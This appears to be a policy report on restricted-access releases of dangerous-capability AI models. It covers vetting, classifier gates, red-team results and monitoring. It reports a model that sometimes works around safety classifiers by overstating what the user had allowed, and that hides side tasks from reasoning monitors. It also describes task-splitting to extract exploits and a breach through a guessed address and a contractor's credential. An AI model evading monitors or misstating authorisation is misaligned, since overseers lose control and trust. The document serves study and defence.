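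|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

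The exception for Astra was new. About a week earlier, OpenAI's page had listed reduced refusals on that model for Red customers only. OpenAI could widen access within days because it only had to change the service, not the model.

Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device for signing in. OpenAI switches off passwords and emailed or texted codes for these accounts, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements.

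An approved organisation gets access only after an administrator enables Daybreak for chosen staff or projects. Users must also have it switched on when they make a request. For GPT-6 Cyber, programs that call the model must connect from an approved internet address, which makes a stolen credential much less useful. Organisations are not allowed to pass their access on to customers, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

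Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page sets similar terms. Google checks the security history and ethical record of each organisation that applies. Only internal teams for cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing may use the restricted model. Team members must sign in with a phishing-resistant method, and the organisation must track their use. This leaves employers to do much of the vetting of individual users.

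Anthropic has separate verification programmes for the life sciences and for cybersecurity, so approval in one doesn't have to grant access through the other. When Mythos 5.1 launched, Anthropic offered it through the life sciences programme and planned to add the cyber programme soon. According to tbreak, Anthropic at first limited access to a set of US organisations.

The companies disclose much less about whom they admit. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the first users of Astra's full cyber capabilities included the US government and companies in its trusted access programme, but declined to name the organisations. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which gives a large infrastructure company an advantage over a small one. Google published no selection criteria when it restricted an earlier cyber model in July, according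 to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. Without names, criteria or rejection rates, outsiders can't judge whether the vetting rejects the right people.

Defenders without special access can have legitimate work refused or flagged. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many faced high refusal rates on leading models before OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic reduced false alarms between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but deliberately left Fable 5.1's classifiers more sensitive than those on Claude Opus 5.

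A restricted release can also grow to include so many users that it is barely restricted. In July, Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reported that Google's safety framework treats access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners as a "low-risk" restricted release, not a public deployment. Google then had more than 15 biosecurity partnerships. If Google applies the same label to Fairwind, the label will cover more than 650 organisations. As with key holders, each new user adds to the risk, so a developer should reassess that risk as a programme grows, even if the admission rules stay the same.

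### What the developers tested before release

Anthropic tested the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. In one test, which left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, the model wrote working exploits for known Firefox flaws in 245 of 250 attempts.

The biology and chemistry results were harder to interpret. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero out of four. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model could help people with basic training make known weapons, so it takes the stricter option and treats the model as if it could.

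Anthropic ran separate tests on Fable 5.1's gate with an automated attacker that can make 400 calls to the model in each attempt. The attacker learns when the gate has blocked it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 had. These tests are a form of adaptive red-teaming, but a real attacker could make more calls.

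The outside company Trajectory Labs also tested the gate. It spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for published flaws, and never got a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, however, its testers split the job into harmless-looking requests and never told the model the target or the goal. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, which the testers completed with the help of a less capable model. Vanagas and colleagues warned about people who pool their outputs, but in these sessions a single person combined outputs from two models.

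Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. If so, little restricted capability got past the gate in those sessions. Anthropic could test this prediction by giving the weaker model the same tasks alone.

Two other companies had less success. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

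Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It gives the example of a jailbreak that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and effective across many tasks on a model that provides a lot of uplift. A narrow method that took an expert several days might not qualify as critical, so some attacks could have succeeded despite this finding.

The most detailed outside tests of GPT-6 Astra measured capability. AISI switched off the classifiers in its September tests, so the results don't show how well OpenAI's gate works. Google says internal and external red teams have tested Argon's safeguards, and it takes part in a voluntary US government process for examining models before release. According to Inc. Russia, no independent party had confirmed Google's benchmark results for Argon at launch.

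### Monitoring, and a reported breach

Developers still supervise approved users of hosted models to some extent. Anthropic's protections include a bug bounty, intelligence on likely attackers and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. OpenAI says its monitoring of Astra can stop activity that may be unauthorised. The company also believes, based on retrospective tests, that its production safeguards would have prevented the breach of Hugging Face. This is its own assessment, and it doesn't cover internal work that runs without those safeguards.

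Google's monitors follow both Argon's written reasoning and its actions, and can stop the model. Such monitoring is less useful if the reasoning doesn't reveal what the model is doing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling the content of its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* likewise calls for auditing methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. A developer who relaxes refusals for vetted users therefore shouldn't rely on written reasoning alone to notice misuse.

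Mythos 5.1 is also somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. This matters most in the restricted tier, where there are fewer classifiers to stop a false claim from leading to a harmful action. During internal use, Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, but that could still mean almost 100 in every million.

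According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), members of a Discord group gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's restricted model during the first months of limited access by guessing its web address from the company's naming conventions and using a contractor's access. By June, Anthropic had expanded official access to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

The source is a commentary, not an investigation, so the details are uncertain. If they are right, the group got in through a predictable address and a contractor's credential, without defeating a classifier. Secret addresses offer little protection, so a service should check every request against a current list of approved users. It should also apply the same controls to contractors as to customers.

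### Inkling, an open-weight release without a gate

Thinking Machines published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, without locking any of their capabilities. It based the decision on whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the models' image and audio support, or their ease of customisation, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

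The company ran three kinds of test:

- Its own evaluations covered dangerous knowledge and skills, general misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages.
- Four outside organisations got early access. FAR.AI tested chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users.
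- The company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

All three gave similar results. The models performed about as well as other open-weight models, and the versions without refusals provided no new uplift on the dangerous tasks. Thinking Machines concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

The fine-tuning study is the most relevant, because anyone who downloads the models could do the same. But the company trained the models to comply, which removes refusals without necessarily teaching new skills. An attacker could also train them on virology papers or examples of exploits. The company's statement gives no scores, so readers can't see how close the models came to exceeding existing ones. It also doesn't specify whether the comparison models had their refusals removed. If they hadn't,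 those models may be more capable than the comparison suggests, which would make Inkling look more dangerous relative to them than it is.

The test also depends on earlier releases. If another developer publishes a dangerous model, a later model can match it and still pass. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can build up in the same way. The test is still useful for a model behind the frontier, because withholding that model would do little to stop an attacker who can download an equally capable one.

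For future releases, Thinking Machines plans to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. One stage it proposes, giving vetted safety researchers access to the model's internals before the public, would suit a gated open-weight model particularly well. Researchers could attack a TLM with almost the same access as someone who downloads it, while the developer could still cancel the release.

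The table separates what each developer reports about its own release from what outsiders tested.

| Release | Reported by the developer | Tested by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Cyber scores, the classifiers' coverage, results of the automated attacker | The gate, by three companies whose results Anthropic published |
| GPT-6 Astra | The strength of the safeguards on the general version | Capability, by AISI and Irregular, which published their own findings |
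| Gemini 4 Argon | Benchmark scores, monitoring | The safeguards, by external red teams, according to Google |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small | Comparison with other open models, fine-tuning study | Four areas of risk, by organisations whose findings Thinking Machines summarised |

None of these outside tests examined how developers vet users. With the developer's agreement, an auditor could test this by submitting false applications and counting how many are approved.

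### Are gates in the weights used in practice?

None of these releases has a gate built into its weights. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any production model. The TLM is even further from practical use because it exists only in small research models.

Roland and colleagues argue that existing tiered access is too coarse because it applies to whole models and whole accounts, so a user gets either every capability or a weaker model for everything. The Fable arrangement partly fixes this. A Fable 5.1 user gets the strong model for most work and Opus 4.8 only for flagged requests, and Anthropic can relax the biology safeguards for a vetted laboratory without relaxing the cyber ones. Roland and colleagues' other objection still applies, since the model behind the classifiers keeps all its knowledge, which a successful jailbreak can reach.

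Service-level gates are easy to adjust, which may explain why hosted developers prefer them. This flexibility is valuable because the boundary between attack and defence is still shifting. Anthropic allowed source-code vulnerability searches in Fable 5.1 that it had restricted in Fable 5, and OpenAI changed who could use Astra with reduced refusals within about a week. With a GRAM model, the developer can quickly switch off a whole module, but moving one kind of task from the restricted side to the public side would probably require new labels and more training.

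This advantage disappears when a developer publishes the weights, so open-weight developers have the most to gain from a gate inside the weights. Thinking Machines is interested in a related approach, keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. It suggests that this may work in biology, where much of the knowledge consists of specific protocols, reagents and experimental results that a model learns from particular documents. But a capable model might work out what the developer removed. The company regards this as an open research question, and its decision to publish Inkling didn't depend on the answer.
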